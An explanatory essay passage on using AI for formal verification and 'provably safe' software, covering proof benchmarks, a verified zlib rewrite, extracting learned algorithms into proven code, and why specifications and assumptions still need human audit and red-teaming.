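In a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, including the OpenAI results that *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* discusses. But the benchmark gave the models the specifications, so it measured only how well they could write programs and prove that the programs met them.

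A compression program shows why the specification matters. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that a team used AI in 2026 to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This worst-case guarantee holds for every possible file. However, a program that copied each file without compressing it would also satisfy the guarantee, which does not cover corrupted files that the compressor never produced.

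AI can also help replace a learned component with a designed one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that learned to add. An automated method extracted the algorithm as Python code, and researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This restores the guarantee that is usually weakened by using a learned component, but it works only for tasks that people can specify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but cannot write down how to recognise their own mother.

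Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but would not soon help with world models and specifications. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a doctoral mathematician by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. Progress in theorem proving has confirmed Omohundro's forecast, while ARIA's retreat from physical systems is some evidence for Dickson's doubts about world models and specifications. AI could still help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts conflict, but a person would have to decide which draft is right.

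Ammann's revised plan acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. The cybersecurity call warns that specifications may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned for an independent red team to spend one week of each eight-week cycle trying to break the verified software. Even if the attacks fail, the claim that the specification covers what matters will rest on empirical evidence rather than proof.
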